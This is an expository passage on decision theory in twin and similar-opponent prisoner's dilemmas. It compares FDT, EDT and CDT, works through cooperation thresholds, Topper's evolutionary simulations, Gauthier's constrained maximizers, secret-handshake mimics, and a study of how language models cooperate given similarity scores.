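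Yudkowsky and Soares prefer FDT because of how it reaches cooperation. They say its method is closer to CDT's than to EDT's, and they claim that it therefore avoids the losses that come from acting on mere correlations. They support the distinction by asking what a CDT agent would do if she could bind herself in advance. In Newcomb's problem, if she gets the chance before the predictor makes a forecast, she binds herself to take one box, since this will cause the predictor to fill the box. In the smoking lesion problem, if she gets the chance before the cancer spreads, she refuses to bind herself not to smoke, because doing so would not improve her health.

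The test shows that a predictor differs from a lesion even by causal standards. A twin also passes the test, because an agent who expects someone to copy her tomorrow could commit today to cooperating, and both copies would inherit the commitment.

Defenders of EDT answer the lesion case with the tickle defense. If the lesion works by giving people a desire to smoke, then an agent who notices this desire already has evidence of the lesion. Smoking gives her no further evidence, so she can smoke. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the versions of EDT that permit smoking for this reason also recommend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. If Lewis is right that the twin game has the same structure, agents who follow those versions would also defect against their copies. An evidential decision theorist would then have to give up either smoking in the lesion case or the million dollars in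 Newcomb's problem. FDT agents get both, but this advantage over EDT depends on considering the twin game together with the lesion case, which has only one player.

### Getting cooperation from causal decision theory

*Anthropic decision theory* (2011) grants that CDT agents won't cooperate with agents they can't influence, but adds that a common ancestor of two such agents would want both to cooperate. People who can commit in advance can reach the same result without a new theory of choice. This doesn't help a CDT agent who first hears about the game after the copying, because by then her commitment would affect only her own move.

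Some philosophers have instead revised CDT so that an agent takes the link with her copy into account when she decides. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* names versions by Wolfgang Spohn and Roland Poellinger. As in FDT, the agent in these theories influences the prediction and her own act together, in some sense that isn't merely evidential.

In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) keep the usual account of what the agent can cause but change her beliefs about who she is. ("Anthropics" here means reasoning about which observer one might be.) Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem simulates the agent to find out what she will do. The agent can't tell whether she is real or simulated, so she gives each possibility a probability of one half. If she is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor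 to put $1,000,000 in the opaque box. If she is real, taking one box costs her $1,000. Taking one box is therefore better on average by 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500.

The same reasoning can produce cooperation between twins, but only if the agent has unusual preferences. Call the twins Dorothea and Theodora, and suppose the agent thinks she is equally likely to be either but wants money only for Dorothea. Cooperating costs Dorothea $1,000 if the agent is Dorothea and gives Dorothea $1,000,000 if the agent is Theodora, so the expected gain from cooperating is again $499,500. If the agent instead wants money for herself, whichever twin she is, cooperating costs her $1,000 in both cases, so she defects. Players in a prisoner's dilemma are normally selfish in this second way.

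Cooper and colleagues assume a single utility function that stays the same whichever player the agent turns out to be. The argument for cooperation depends on this assumption, which is plausible for a simulation that shares the real agent's goals but much less plausible for a twin with her own bank account.

In their own example, Dorothea chooses once, but Theodora takes a drug that erases her memory and chooses on two separate awakenings. Theodora counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. The payoffs are 5, 3, 2 and 0. In one version, Theodora behaves as she would if, on each awakening, she simulated Dorothea three times and followed the majority with probability 5/6. Dorothea reasons that there are six simulations and only one real Dorothea, so she thinks she is in a simulation with probability 6/7. Dividing probability in proportion to the expected number of instances is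 called Generalised Thirding.

Dorothea then looks for a policy that she would have no reason to abandon if she expected to follow it. There are three:

| Dorothea's probability of cooperating | Her expected payoff |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 2.08 |
| about 0.36 | about 1.68 |
| about 0.88 | about 2.19 |

The last policy is the best one available, and the middle one is the worst. CDT with these beliefs therefore permits the best policy, but it also permits others. Cooper and colleagues prove that the best policy is always among those it permits, provided that the other players' probabilities change smoothly with the agent's own and that each player randomises independently every time she acts. They also prove that if the other players' probabilities can jump, then in some problems no reasonable beliefs about who one is would make CDT permit the best policy.

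Even a small visible difference between the twins can lead them to defect. If their shoes are different colors, Dorothea can look down and see that she isn't Theodora. She would then have no chance of affecting Theodora's move, and would defect. Cooper and colleagues avoid this by letting an agent assign some probability to being a player whose observations differ from her own, so Dorothea has to allow that she might be Theodora even while looking at Dorothea's shoes. An FDT agent can be certain which twin she is and still cooperate, provided that the color of her shoes doesn't affect how either twin decides.

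## Opponents who are similar but not identical

Unlike an exact copy, an opponent who is only similar to the agent will sometimes choose differently from her. Whether she should still cooperate depends on how often this happens and on the payoffs.

### How much agreement cooperation needs

Let q be the agreement probability: the probability that the opponent's choice matches the agent's, whichever choice she makes. Assume for now that all of this agreement comes from subjunctive dependence, so that an FDT agent can count on it. Her options are then worth:

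- EU(cooperate) = q × R + (1 − q) × S
- EU(defect) = q × P + (1 − q) × T

If the choices match, cooperating earns her R instead of P. If they differ, it earns her S instead of T. Cooperating is therefore better when q × (R − P) is greater than (1 − q) × (T − S), which rearranges to:

q > (T − S) / ((T − S) + (R − P))

In any prisoner's dilemma, T − S is larger than R − P, so the threshold is always above one half. She therefore never has a reason to cooperate with an opponent who matches her choice only half the time.

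The game in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* has payoffs of 10 for defecting alone, 7 for mutual cooperation, 4 for mutual defection and 1 for cooperating alone. The agent cooperates if q, the probability that her opponent makes the same choice as she does, is above 9 / (9 + 3) = 0.75. If q is 0.8, cooperating is worth 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 1 = 5.8 and defecting is worth 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 10 = 5.2, so she cooperates. If q is 0.7, cooperating is worth 5.2 and defecting is worth 5.8, so she defects.

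With the million-dollar payoffs, the threshold is 1,001,000 / 2,000,000 = 0.5005. Even an opponent who matches her choice 51% of the time is similar enough for her to cooperate, since cooperating then yields $510,000 on average and defecting $491,000.

These numbers can be derived more simply. In both games, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by a fixed amount and raises the other player's by a fixed amount, whatever the other player does. The loss and gain are 3 and 6 in one game, and $1,000 and $1,000,000 in the other. An agent who cooperates raises the probability of receiving the gain from 1 − q to q. She should cooperate if this increase, 2q − 1, is more than the ratio of the loss to the gain, which is 1/2 in the first game and 1/1,000 in the second.

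The same reasoning applies if the agent doesn't know whether her opponent is an exact copy of her or somebody unrelated. An unrelated player's move doesn't depend on hers, so only the probability of facing a copy matters. For cooperation to be the better choice, that probability has to exceed 1/2 in the first game and 1/1,000 in the second.

A phrase like "80% correlated" is ambiguous. It could mean that the opponent's choice matches hers 80% of the time, in which case q is 0.8. It could also mean that he follows her reasoning 80% of the time and tosses a coin otherwise. He then also matches her on half of the coin tosses, so q is 0.9.

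A CDT agent still defects at every value of q, while an EDT agent uses the formula regardless of why the players' choices agree. An FDT agent can use it only for agreement that arises because her opponent's choice depends on her decision procedure, so she needs to know whether their similarity creates any such dependence.

### The objection from approximations

In Levinstein and Soares's version of the twin game, the opponent runs "a close approximation" of the agent's algorithm. The agent reasons that if her algorithm returned "defect", the opponent would defect too, and Levinstein and Soares assume that she is right. The blog post *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners’ Dilemma* argues against this step.

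No real agent can carry out the ideal theory's calculations in full. An FDT agent might estimate expected payoffs from random samples, or fall back on rules of thumb when planning takes too long, and her opponent takes different shortcuts. Their procedures are therefore different functions, and a graph of the game needs a separate variable for each. Both variables depend on what the ideal theory prescribes, since both agents are trying to follow it, but neither depends on the other. When the FDT agent sets her own procedure's output to "cooperate", this doesn't change her opponent's output. According to this argument, she therefore defects, just as she would against a stranger.

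Two similar agents may still make the same choice most of the time. Suppose each does what the ideal theory prescribes with probability 0.9, and their errors are independent. Their choices match if both get it right or both get it wrong, which has probability 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. This is above the threshold of 0.75 in the game with payoffs of 10, 7, 4 and 1. But an FDT agent ignores this agreement, because it comes from a common source that the agent's own output doesn't affect.

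She and her opponent might happen to use the same approximation, but according to the post, there are so many ways to approximate a theory, perhaps infinitely many, that an exact match is too unlikely to help. The probability she needs depends on the payoffs, though, and with the million-dollar payoffs it is only slightly more than one in 1,000. Two programs from the same developer could plausibly reach that probability, but two agents with separate origins probably couldn't.

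Cooperation is also more likely if the opponent's procedure is a copy of the agent's with some noise added. The opponent's output then depends on the agent's, so the agent has a reason to cooperate, and the opponent will usually cooperate too.

The objection relies on a strict standard for when two functions are the same. The post treats a decision theory as a table with an entry for every possible situation, so two tables that differ in even one entry count as different functions. But in the basic version of FDT, an agent sets only the output for her present observation. It isn't obvious why she should care that her opponent would act differently in some unrelated situation.

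However, comparing single entries counts too many opponents as the same as the agent. A machine that always prints "cooperate" has the same entry for the twin game as an FDT agent, but it would still print "cooperate" if the agent defected. An FDT agent needs a standard that counts two differently designed calculators as the same but excludes this machine, and Yudkowsky and Soares don't provide one.

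A commenter thinks the post takes the rules for drawing these graphs too seriously. To the commenter, the graphs are practical models, and agents who care about different things may draw them differently. An agent could then add a separate variable for the reasoning she shares with her opponent. She would still have to explain why she should set that variable rather than the one for her own procedure.

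### Possible repairs

The post's preferred fix is to replace the do operation with conditional probabilities. The agent asks how likely her opponent is to cooperate given that her own procedure returns "cooperate". If she initially thinks the ideal theory is equally likely to prescribe either move, this probability is 0.82 in the example above. Cooperating is worth 5.92 and defecting 5.08, so she cooperates. She otherwise reasons like an FDT agent who chooses policies, judging each policy by the beliefs she had before she observed anything. The resulting theory is a form of updateless evidential decision theory.

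This theory avoids some of the trouble that EDT agents get into. In the termite letter problem, an agent who judges policies before any letter arrives refuses to pay, because a policy of paying is no evidence about whether the house has termites, and its only effect is to cost her $1,000 when the house is clean. But she has given up the distinction between dependence and mere correlation, which was supposed to be FDT's advantage over EDT. The post also mentions Troll Bridge, a logical counterpart of the smoking lesion. The usual view is that the version with interventions gives the right answer there and the evidential version doesn't, but the post leaves open what the problem's lesson is.

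The evidential link also disappears when an agent knows what the ideal theory prescribes, because the two agents' errors in the example are independent given that prescription. An agent who has worked out that the theory prescribes cooperation will expect her opponent to cooperate with probability 0.9 whatever she does. Her own choice then gives her no further evidence about his, so she defects. The post includes the condition that nothing "screens off" the correlation in this way, but agents who understand their theory well are the most likely to violate it.

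Another repair keeps the interventions and looks for a part of the procedure that both agents share. Perhaps both follow the ideal theory exactly in simple cases, including the standard prisoner's dilemma, and approximate it only in harder ones. Setting the output of the shared part would then change both acts. The post raises two difficulties:

- The agents would have to divide simple cases from hard ones in exactly the same way, which is unlikely if one has more computing power. This relies on the strict standard again, since the two could disagree about other games and still both treat this one as simple.
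- Important decisions in the real world are rarely simple, so agents would seldom follow the ideal theory exactly when it mattered. This is harder to answer.

Agents might instead agree, without communicating, on one standard way to approximate the theory. But the agent with more computing power would then have to give up some accuracy, and the agreement would have to be extremely precise.

In the last repair, each agent reasons from the ideal theory that both are trying to follow. One agent knows that both their procedures depend on this theory, so she imagines that she is setting its output. If it returned "cooperate", her opponent would probably cooperate too. But she is now imagining herself as an ideal agent playing against an opponent who only approximates the ideal. She knows that he also imagines that he is an ideal agent, and that he will cooperate if he thinks he faces another one.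 She can then gain by defecting against him. He reasons the same way about her, so both defect.

### Whether two agents run the same function

Apart from the switch to conditional probabilities, these repairs assume there is a fact about which function each agent computes. The philosopher William MacAskill denies this in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. He describes an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that is identical, except that it shows a minus sign wherever ours shows none, and no sign wherever ours shows a minus.

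If the sign means the same in both places, the foreign calculator works out the sum and then gives its negative, so the two machines compute different functions. If people in the foreign land use the sign to mark positive numbers, the machines compute the same function and differ only in notation. The machines' inner workings don't determine which description is right. MacAskill concludes that there are just two physical processes, and that whether they run the same algorithm depends on how their outputs are interpreted. If so, whether an opponent runs the agent's procedure also depends on interpretation, and FDT gives no definite advice.

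Commenters replied that the agent doesn't need the two functions to be the same. The calculators are isomorphic, meaning that each output of one corresponds to exactly one output of the other, so anyone who knows the rule can work out one display from the other, whatever the signs mean. The game determines which correspondence matters. In a prisoner's dilemma, the payoffs depend on which button each player presses, so a player whose program calls cooperation "1" can treat an opponent whose program calls it "0" as a twin. If the opponent's program is the same as hers but always presses the opposite button, she would get S by cooperating and T by defecting, so she would defect.

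This handles the calculator case, but MacAskill has a broader worry. Most accounts of physical computation allow many correspondences between physical states and the steps of a computation. Part of the US economy might happen to correspond to the agent's algorithm under one of them, so she would have to imagine a different economy whenever she imagined a different output. A commenter on MacAskill's draft agreed that this is one of the main obstacles and that a successful account would have to rule out such cases.

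The same reader offered two further defenses. The first is that the dependencies may be part of an agent's beliefs, like her probabilities, and need not be objective facts. The reader conceded that this adds to the indeterminacy decision theorists already tolerate. It also creates a practical problem for similar players, because one may cooperate while the other defects if only one of them believes that their choices depend on a shared function. The second defense is that we need facts about computation anyway, for example to say which systems are conscious if consciousness depends on which computations occur. That will persuade only people who already hold this view of the mind.

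MacAskill also objects that FDT makes too much depend on tiny differences. If a process gradually changes from a mere statistical regularity into something that models the agent, her best choice must suddenly change at some point. Commenters answered that every theory has such points. It is not strange, for example, that an agent cooperates with an opponent whose q is just above 0.75 and defects against one whose q is just below it.

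This answer works if the dependence weakens gradually, because the values of cooperating and defecting are then almost equal near the threshold. It doesn't work if the dependence is all or nothing, as in the objection from approximations. With payoffs of 10, 7, 4 and 1, an FDT agent gains 3 by cooperating with an exact copy. If the slightest change to the copy removed the dependence, she would instead gain 3 by defecting.

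The reader of MacAskill's draft suggested how dependence might be partial. MacAskill had imagined a predictor who bases predictions on nationality, because Scots tend to take one box in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the agent is a Scot who takes both boxes, for reasons to do with a fairy tale that 10% of Scots read as children. When she imagines taking one box, she should perhaps imagine the tale's other readers doing so too. If she played a prisoner's dilemma against a randomly chosen Scot, there would be a 10% chance that her opponent's choice depended on the same reasoning as hers. That chance would justify cooperating for the million-dollar payoffs but not for payoffs of 10, 7, 4 and 1.

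### Unequal payoffs and roles

Even two perfect FDT agents may lack the dependence between their decisions that cooperation requires if their situations differ. In most real dilemmas, one player has more at stake than the other, so the players are in different roles, A and B. An agent who sets her output for role A doesn't change the output for role B, as with the two numbered cards in the game with red and green buttons. Each agent therefore gains by defecting.

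*FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma* suggests that the agents can solve this by choosing a policy as if they didn't yet know their roles, an idea it traces to John Rawls and John Harsanyi. Both agents then face the same question of what to do in role A and what to do in role B. Because they answer it with the same procedure, each can treat the other's policy as the same as her own.

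The policy "cooperate in both roles" is often the best, but not always. Suppose the agent thinks she is equally likely to be in either role, and that role B has payoffs of 10, 7, 4 and 1. The table shows the average payoff of each policy for two versions of role A, one with payoffs of 11, 8, 4 and 1, and the other with payoffs of 100, 70, 40 and 10.

| Policy | Role A has slightly higher payoffs | Role A has payoffs ten times as high |
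|---|---|---|
| Cooperate in both roles | 7.5 | 38.5 |
| Defect only in role A | 6 | 50.5 |
| Defect only in role B | 5.5 | 10 |
| Defect in both roles | 4 | 22 |

When the roles are nearly equal, both players cooperate. When A has ten times as much at stake, the best policy is for B to cooperate while A defects. B then gets 1, although she would have got 4 if both had defected. Dependence alone therefore doesn't guarantee that unequal players will both cooperate. The result also requires measuring the payoffs in the two roles on a common scale. Ordinary game theory doesn't need a common scale, because multiplying all of one player's payoffs by ten doesn't change how she should play.

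Under this method, an agent who already knows her role must still give weight to payoffs in the other role, and she must expect her opponent to do the same. An agent who simply wants money for herself may see no reason to consider those payoffs. Unequal computing power is another difficulty described in the post. Agents could treat it as another difference between roles and choose a policy before knowing who has more, but the stronger agent might then have to leave some of her computing power unused.

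### Games in which players observe their similarity

In *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023) point out that people copy software all the time, though few humans meet a copy of themselves. An AI agent could easily play against an opponent produced by the same learning algorithm from similar training data. They complain that the philosophical literature offers little guidance on how to build agents that cooperate in such cases.

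*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) looks at the game from the point of view of the people who choose the agents. Each of two people submits a policy to play on her behalf. Before moving, each policy receives a number that indicates how different the two policies are. The number may include random noise, but the players can trust it, perhaps because it comes from a neutral mediator.

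In the main example, each policy cooperates if the reported difference is no higher than its threshold. The reported difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random number between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each policy. Suppose one person submits a threshold of 1/2 and the other 3/4. The gap is 1/4, so the first policy cooperates if its random number is at most 1/4, and the second if its number is at most 1/2. Their probabilities of cooperating are 1/4 and 1/2.

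Now suppose both players submit a threshold of 1. The gap is zero, so both always cooperate. With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, each gets 3. If one player lowers her threshold to 0.9, the gap becomes 0.1, so her policy defects 20% of the time and her opponent's defects 10% of the time. She gains 1 whenever her own policy defects and loses 3 whenever her opponent's does, so her expected payoff falls to 3 + 0.2 − 0.3 = 2.9. She would also lose by raising her threshold, so mutual cooperation is a Nash equilibrium.

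Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, with a suitable measure of difference, an equilibrium can produce any outcome that gives each player at least what she could secure against an opponent trying to minimize her payoff. This includes outcomes in which one player cooperates more than the other. They also prove a narrower result for symmetric games in which each player's act adds a fixed amount to each payoff. Suppose the measure treats the players symmetrically, no policy looks more similar to a given policy than an exact copy does, and some further assumptions hold. Then an equilibrium gives both players the same payoff if no other equilibrium is better for one player without being worse for the other. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium, for example if neither policy would cooperate even with a copy.

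They also tested whether neural networks could learn to cooperate in this way, using a more complicated prisoner's dilemma in which networks can cooperate to different degrees. The payoff is −1 for mutual cooperation and −5 for mutual defection. When two networks started at random and took turns improving their play against each other, all 26 runs ended in mutual defection. In another 28 runs, the researchers first trained each network to do well against copies of itself and against random opponents. Of these runs, 26 ended in partial cooperation, and the average payoff over all 28 was about −2.77. The networks cooperated almost fully after the initial training but cooperated less once they trained against each other.

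These results show that cooperation doesn't require exact copies, provided that similarity is visible, but they don't show that FDT agents would cooperate with similar opponents. The people who submit policies can use causal reasoning, because the policy a person submits affects the number her opponent's policy receives. Oesterheld and colleagues say they take this perspective to avoid the philosophical dispute. An agent who is already in the game and has just read the number can't influence her opponent this way, so she still faces the question of whether her opponent's choice depends on hers.

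### Language models and similarity scores

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) put nine large language models (LLMs) in this second position. They asked each model to play a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. They told it to maximize its own points and gave it a figure, from 0% to 100%, for how similar the other player's decision-making was to its own.

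Without any mention of similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. When given a similarity score, six of the nine models went from always defecting at 0% to always cooperating at 100%, reaching full cooperation between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at a score of 80%, in 70% of trials, and never at the highest scores. GPT-4o mixed the two moves throughout. Each setting had only ten answers, so small differences between scores mean little.

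To explain the pattern, Kundu and colleagues define an equilibrium for similar players. Each player asks what would happen if she switched to another strategy, given that her opponent would make the same switch with probability b and otherwise not switch. If b is 0, this gives the ordinary Nash equilibrium. If b is 1, the players choose whatever is best for both when they act alike, as exact copies would. In the game the models played, full cooperation is the only equilibrium of this kind if b is above 1/2. Cooperating instead of defecting raises the probability that the opponent cooperates by b in this definition, and by 2q − 1 if the players agree with probability q, so b above 1/2 is equivalent to q above 0.75. For values of b between 0 and 1, some other games have no such equilibrium.

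Under the definition, models should also need less similarity to cooperate when cooperation is worth more. The researchers added 3 points to a player's payoff whenever the other player cooperated, which lowers the required b from 50% to 20%. Three of the five models they retested then almost always cooperated once the score reached 10% to 30%, while GPT-5.4 mini still never cooperated.

The models' written reasoning showed why they differed. Some treated the similarity score as the probability that the other player would make the same choice, and calculated expected payoffs from it. GPT-5.4 mini tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker whom it couldn't influence, and defected even at 100% similarity, as a CDT agent would. These results don't distinguish FDT from EDT, because the instructions gave only a degree of similarity and did not say whether one choice depended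 on the other.

Kundu and colleagues mention other recent work on similar agents. Meulemans and colleagues (2025) modeled an agent's behavior together with its environment, so that an act the agent is considering helps it predict what others will do. Their 2026 follow-up had LLM agents use past interactions to infer how similar they were to each other. Za, Panos and Cuheln (2026) told models whether the other player would reach the same conclusion, and found that cooperation depended more on this expectation of shared reasoning than on whether both players were the same model.

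Kundu and colleagues also ran a test that comes closer to separating dependence from correlation. They told the models which kind of questions the score came from, such as moral dilemmas or decision problems like Newcomb's. In some trials, they said it came from comparing random die rolls or coin tosses, which gives no information about how the other player decides. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated at high scores anyway. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B mostly recognized these scores as noise, though when the score was 100%, DeepSeek still cooperated in about 25% of trials and Gemma in about 67%. An FDT agent would ignore such a score, and so would an EDT agent who understood where it came from.

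Measured similarity scores then replaced the invented ones. The models' answers to difficult exam questions showed low agreement, and pairs of models that received these scores defected almost every time. When each model instead saw the other's answers and explanations and estimated the similarity itself, the estimates were much higher. The average payoff rose from about 1.02 to 1.62, where mutual defection yields 1 and mutual cooperation yields 2. This gain depended on the higher estimates, and a model that defected regardless could have exploited the others.

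## Prisoner's dilemmas in mixed populations

An agent who plays against many opponents with different decision theories has to work out which of them are like her. Topper (2020) simulated such a population in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* to see which theory would spread.

### Topper's simulation

The population has 10,000 agents of three types. Some always defect, representing CDT agents, and others always cooperate. The FDT agents cooperate when a signal indicates that they are facing another FDT agent, and defect otherwise. They defect even against unconditional cooperators, who would cooperate whatever the FDT procedure returned.

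The payoffs T, R, P and S are again 10, 7, 4 and 1. The signal of an opponent's type is right 90% of the time and indicates each of the two wrong types 5% of the time. Each generation, 1% of the population is replaced, which lets types with higher payoffs become more common, and 0.1% of agents mutate into another type.

Suppose the three types start out equally common. Each agent's average payoff in the first generation then depends on how she does against each type:

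| | Against a cooperator | Against a CDT agent | Against an FDT agent | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | 7 | 1 | 1.3 | 3.1 |
| CDT agent | 10 | 4 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| FDT agent | 9.85 | 3.85 | 6.7 | 6.8 |

The figures with decimals come from misread signals. An FDT agent mistakes a CDT agent for another FDT agent 5% of the time and cooperates, so the CDT agent's expected payoff is 0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × 4 = 4.3 and the FDT agent's is 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 4 = 3.85. When two FDT agents meet, each cooperates with probability 0.9. Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 3 and raises the other player's by 6, so each expects 4 − 0.9 × 3 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.7.

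FDT agents earn slightly less than CDT agents against the other two types, but they more than make up for it in games against each other, and they take over the population. Each then earns 6.7, while a mutant who always defects earns 4.3 and one who always cooperates earns 1.3.

### Varying the signal, the payoffs and the starting mix

Topper found that FDT agents had no advantage at signal accuracies of 0.6 or lower and dominated from about 0.65. The first-generation arithmetic explains why the change happens there, if FDT agents follow the same rule at every accuracy and errors stay evenly divided between the wrong types. While the three types are equally common, FDT agents earn more than CDT agents only if the accuracy is above 2/3. But unconditional cooperators earn the least and soon die out. If this leaves equal numbers of CDT and FDT agents, this threshold falls to 0.6.

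The share of FDT agents matters because they can gain only from one another and lose when they mistakenly cooperate with anyone else. With a 90% accurate signal, they earn less than CDT agents if they make up less than about 6% of the population. This fits another of Topper's results, in which FDT agents overturned a large initial majority of CDT agents only if the simulation included mutation. Selection works against a very small group of FDT agents, but mutation keeps adding to the group and can raise its share until selection favors it.

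Topper also ran the simulation six times with random payoffs, which is a less demanding test than a poor signal. In some games, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by a fixed amount and raises the other player's by a fixed amount. If the signal is 90% accurate and there are equal numbers of each type, FDT agents start out ahead in these games whenever the gain is more than about 1.18 times the loss. The gain is larger than the loss in every such prisoner's dilemma, so FDT agents start behind only when the two are nearly equal.

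### Whether FDT agents ever do worse

In Topper's model, an FDT agent averages 3.85 against a defector and 9.85 against an unconditional cooperator, while a CDT agent gets 4 and 10. These results are exceptions to his claim that FDT never does worse than CDT. The losses are small, but they are enough to keep FDT agents from spreading when they are rare.

A defender of FDT could reply that the simulated agents are not doing what FDT recommends in that situation. If 1% of the population are FDT agents, a signal that identifies an opponent as one of them is right only about 15% of the time, because there are so many CDT agents to misidentify. An FDT agent who knew this would defect regardless of the signal and earn as much as a CDT agent. The simulated agents follow a fixed rule and can't make this adjustment.

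However, an FDT agent who calculates correctly can still earn less than the CDT agents around her. Suppose the three types are again equally common and the signal is right 60% of the time. FDT agents would average 6 if they ignored the signal and always defected, but they average 6.2 if they cooperate when the signal indicates their own type, so they do better by cooperating. CDT agents then average 6.4, because the FDT agents often cooperate with them by mistake. An FDT agent chooses the policy that gives her the highest payoff, even if it helps her rivals more than it helps her, whereas selection depends on how much each type earns relative to the others.

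The simulation also assumes that FDT agents who receive the same signal act alike, which Topper acknowledges is a simplification. FDT agents need this dependence between their choices in order to cooperate. In the simulation, a mutant who becomes an FDT agent immediately has the same procedure as all the others. If agents arrived at FDT separately and approximated it in different ways, the objection from approximations would apply, and it would no longer be clear that FDT tells them to cooperate. The simulation can't settle that question, because it only shows what happens if they do cooperate.

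### Gauthier's constrained maximizers

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier had already described agents who cooperate selectively. *Prisoner Dilemma in maximization constrained* (2021) recounts that he introduced the idea in an earlier article through Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan*, in which Hobbes answers a "Foole" who sees no reason to keep agreements when breaking them would benefit him.

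Gauthier distinguishes two kinds of people. A straightforward maximizer always does whatever benefits her most given what others do, so she defects in a prisoner's dilemma. A constrained maximizer cooperates with people she expects to cooperate in return, and defects against everyone else. Gauthier argues that a rational person would choose to be a constrained maximizer because people are "translucent", meaning that others can often tell what they intend to do, and a person known to be a straightforward maximizer will find few partners.

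According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a constrained maximizer cooperates with unconditional cooperators, since they would return her cooperation. An FDT agent defects against them. So does the "reciprocal cooperator" proposed by Peter Danielson, which cooperates only with players who would cooperate if it cooperated and defect if it defected.

If constrained maximizers replaced the FDT agents in Topper's simulation, CDT agents would lead in the first generation. Using the same 90% accurate signal, and cooperating whenever it indicated an unconditional cooperator or another constrained maximizer, the constrained maximizers would average 5.9, less than the CDT agents' 6.2. FDT agents lead from the start partly because they exploit the unconditional cooperators as thoroughly as CDT agents do. Constrained maximizers would do better later, because the unconditional cooperators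 would still earn the least and dwindle. In a population split evenly between constrained maximizers and CDT agents, the former would average about 5.3 and the latter 4.3.

Gauthier's critics have mostly attacked the idea that a person can choose such a disposition and then act on it. *A Multi-Stage Game Model of Morals by Agreement* (2010) points out that he doesn't specify how people become constrained. Chiotis (2012), in *Morals by Convention*, likewise objects that Gauthier never explains how people internalize the disposition. A straightforward maximizer might sincerely intend to cooperate and later still see that defecting has the higher payoff. Gauthier replies that an act is rational if it follows from a disposition that it was rational to adopt. But someone who now has only the act to choose may wonder why the earlier choice should still guide her.

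FDT answers the objection raised by Gauthier's critics when the opponent runs the same procedure. The agent doesn't need to have committed herself to cooperating beforehand or to resist temptation now, because she sees no extra payoff in defecting when she chooses. A causal decision theorist will still reject her reasoning.

In *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, Franssen (1994) improved Gauthier's argument by allowing for accidental exploitation, which happens when a constrained maximizer misjudges a partner. He argued that even this version fails to justify choosing constraint strategically, and that it may work only for a single person joining a population of simple rule-followers. If the others are also rational, they will choose how to behave, and their choices may change which disposition is best.

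Topper's CDT agents and unconditional cooperators are rule-followers of this kind. They may die out, but they never adapt to the presence of FDT agents. A rational defector in their position could adapt by making herself look like an FDT agent.

### Mimics

The signal in Topper's simulation always depends on an agent's real type, and no mutation lets a defector send the FDT signal. If one mutant defector could send it in a population of FDT agents, the others would read her as one of them 90% of the time and cooperate, so her expected payoff would be 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4. The FDT agents would earn only 6.7 from each other, so her descendants would spread.

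In *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, the economist Robert Frank (1987) gives blushing as an example of a signal that might be hard to fake. A blush that reveals a lie is embarrassing, but a person known to blush has an advantage in situations that require trust. In Frank's model, people acquire tastes that bind them to actions they will later find unattractive, because those tastes help them in such situations. An FDT agent would benefit in the same way from an involuntary sign of how she decides, as long as CDT agents could not produce it.

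Biologists and economists have also studied signals that others can copy. In Robson's *Efficiency in evolutionary games* (1990), a mutant has a signal that doesn't affect payoffs, which Robson calls the "secret handshake", and checks whether each opponent has it too. In the prisoner's dilemma, the mutants cooperate with each other and defect against everyone else. In a population of defectors, they earn the same as everyone else when they meet a defector and more when they meet each other, so they take over. They could do this even if there were very few of them at first because the signal is reliable, whereas Topper's FDT agents lose some of their payoff to misread signals.

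Their success doesn't last, because a mutant who gives the handshake and then defects can invade and replace them, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. Defectors who don't give the handshake can then enter as well. Robson concluded that in a prisoner's dilemma the handshake only delays universal defection. It can do lasting good in a stag hunt, where each player prefers to cooperate if the other does, so a mimic would gain nothing by defecting against cooperators.

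Cooperation can return if another signal is available. Wiseman and Yilankaya (1999), in *Cooperation, Secret Handshakes, and Imitation in the Prisoners' Dilemma*, studied the resulting cycle using signals that cost something to send. Agents with a secret handshake replace defectors, mimics replace them, and a group with a new handshake then replaces the mimics. As the probability of mutation approaches zero, the population cooperates half the time on average. (The abstract of the paper as published in 2001, *Cooperation, secret handshakes, and imitation in the prisoners' dilemma*, makes the weaker claim that cooperation occurs "a positive fraction of the time".)

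In simulations with more frequent mutation, cooperation sometimes lasted for long periods. It generally did better when the payoff for mutual cooperation was much higher than for mutual defection and only a little lower than for defecting alone, though in some cases a higher payoff for defecting alone led to more cooperation. According to the encyclopedia, Santos and colleagues found that cooperation predominates in finite populations if mutations are slow enough and there are many possible signals.

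Agents might instead get better at detecting mimics. *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner’s Dilemma Games* describes an arms race between the ability to read others and the ability to deceive them. Either side could win, or the race could end in a standoff. Frank argued in 1988 that the more agents lose to cheats, the more effort they will evolve to put into scrutinizing partners. By similar reasoning, cheats will evolve to put more effort into deception the more they gain by it.

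FDT agents could protect themselves from mimics, but they couldn't preserve cooperation by reasoning alone. Suppose the signal is perfect except that mimics can send it too. With Topper's payoffs, cooperating with players who send the signal is worthwhile only while more than half of them are real FDT agents. During that time, the FDT agents cooperate and the mimics earn 3 more per game than the FDT agents, so the mimics' share grows. Once it reaches half, the FDT agents have no reason to keep cooperating. If they stop, any two players who send the signal get 4 each when they meet.

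### What recognition does without FDT

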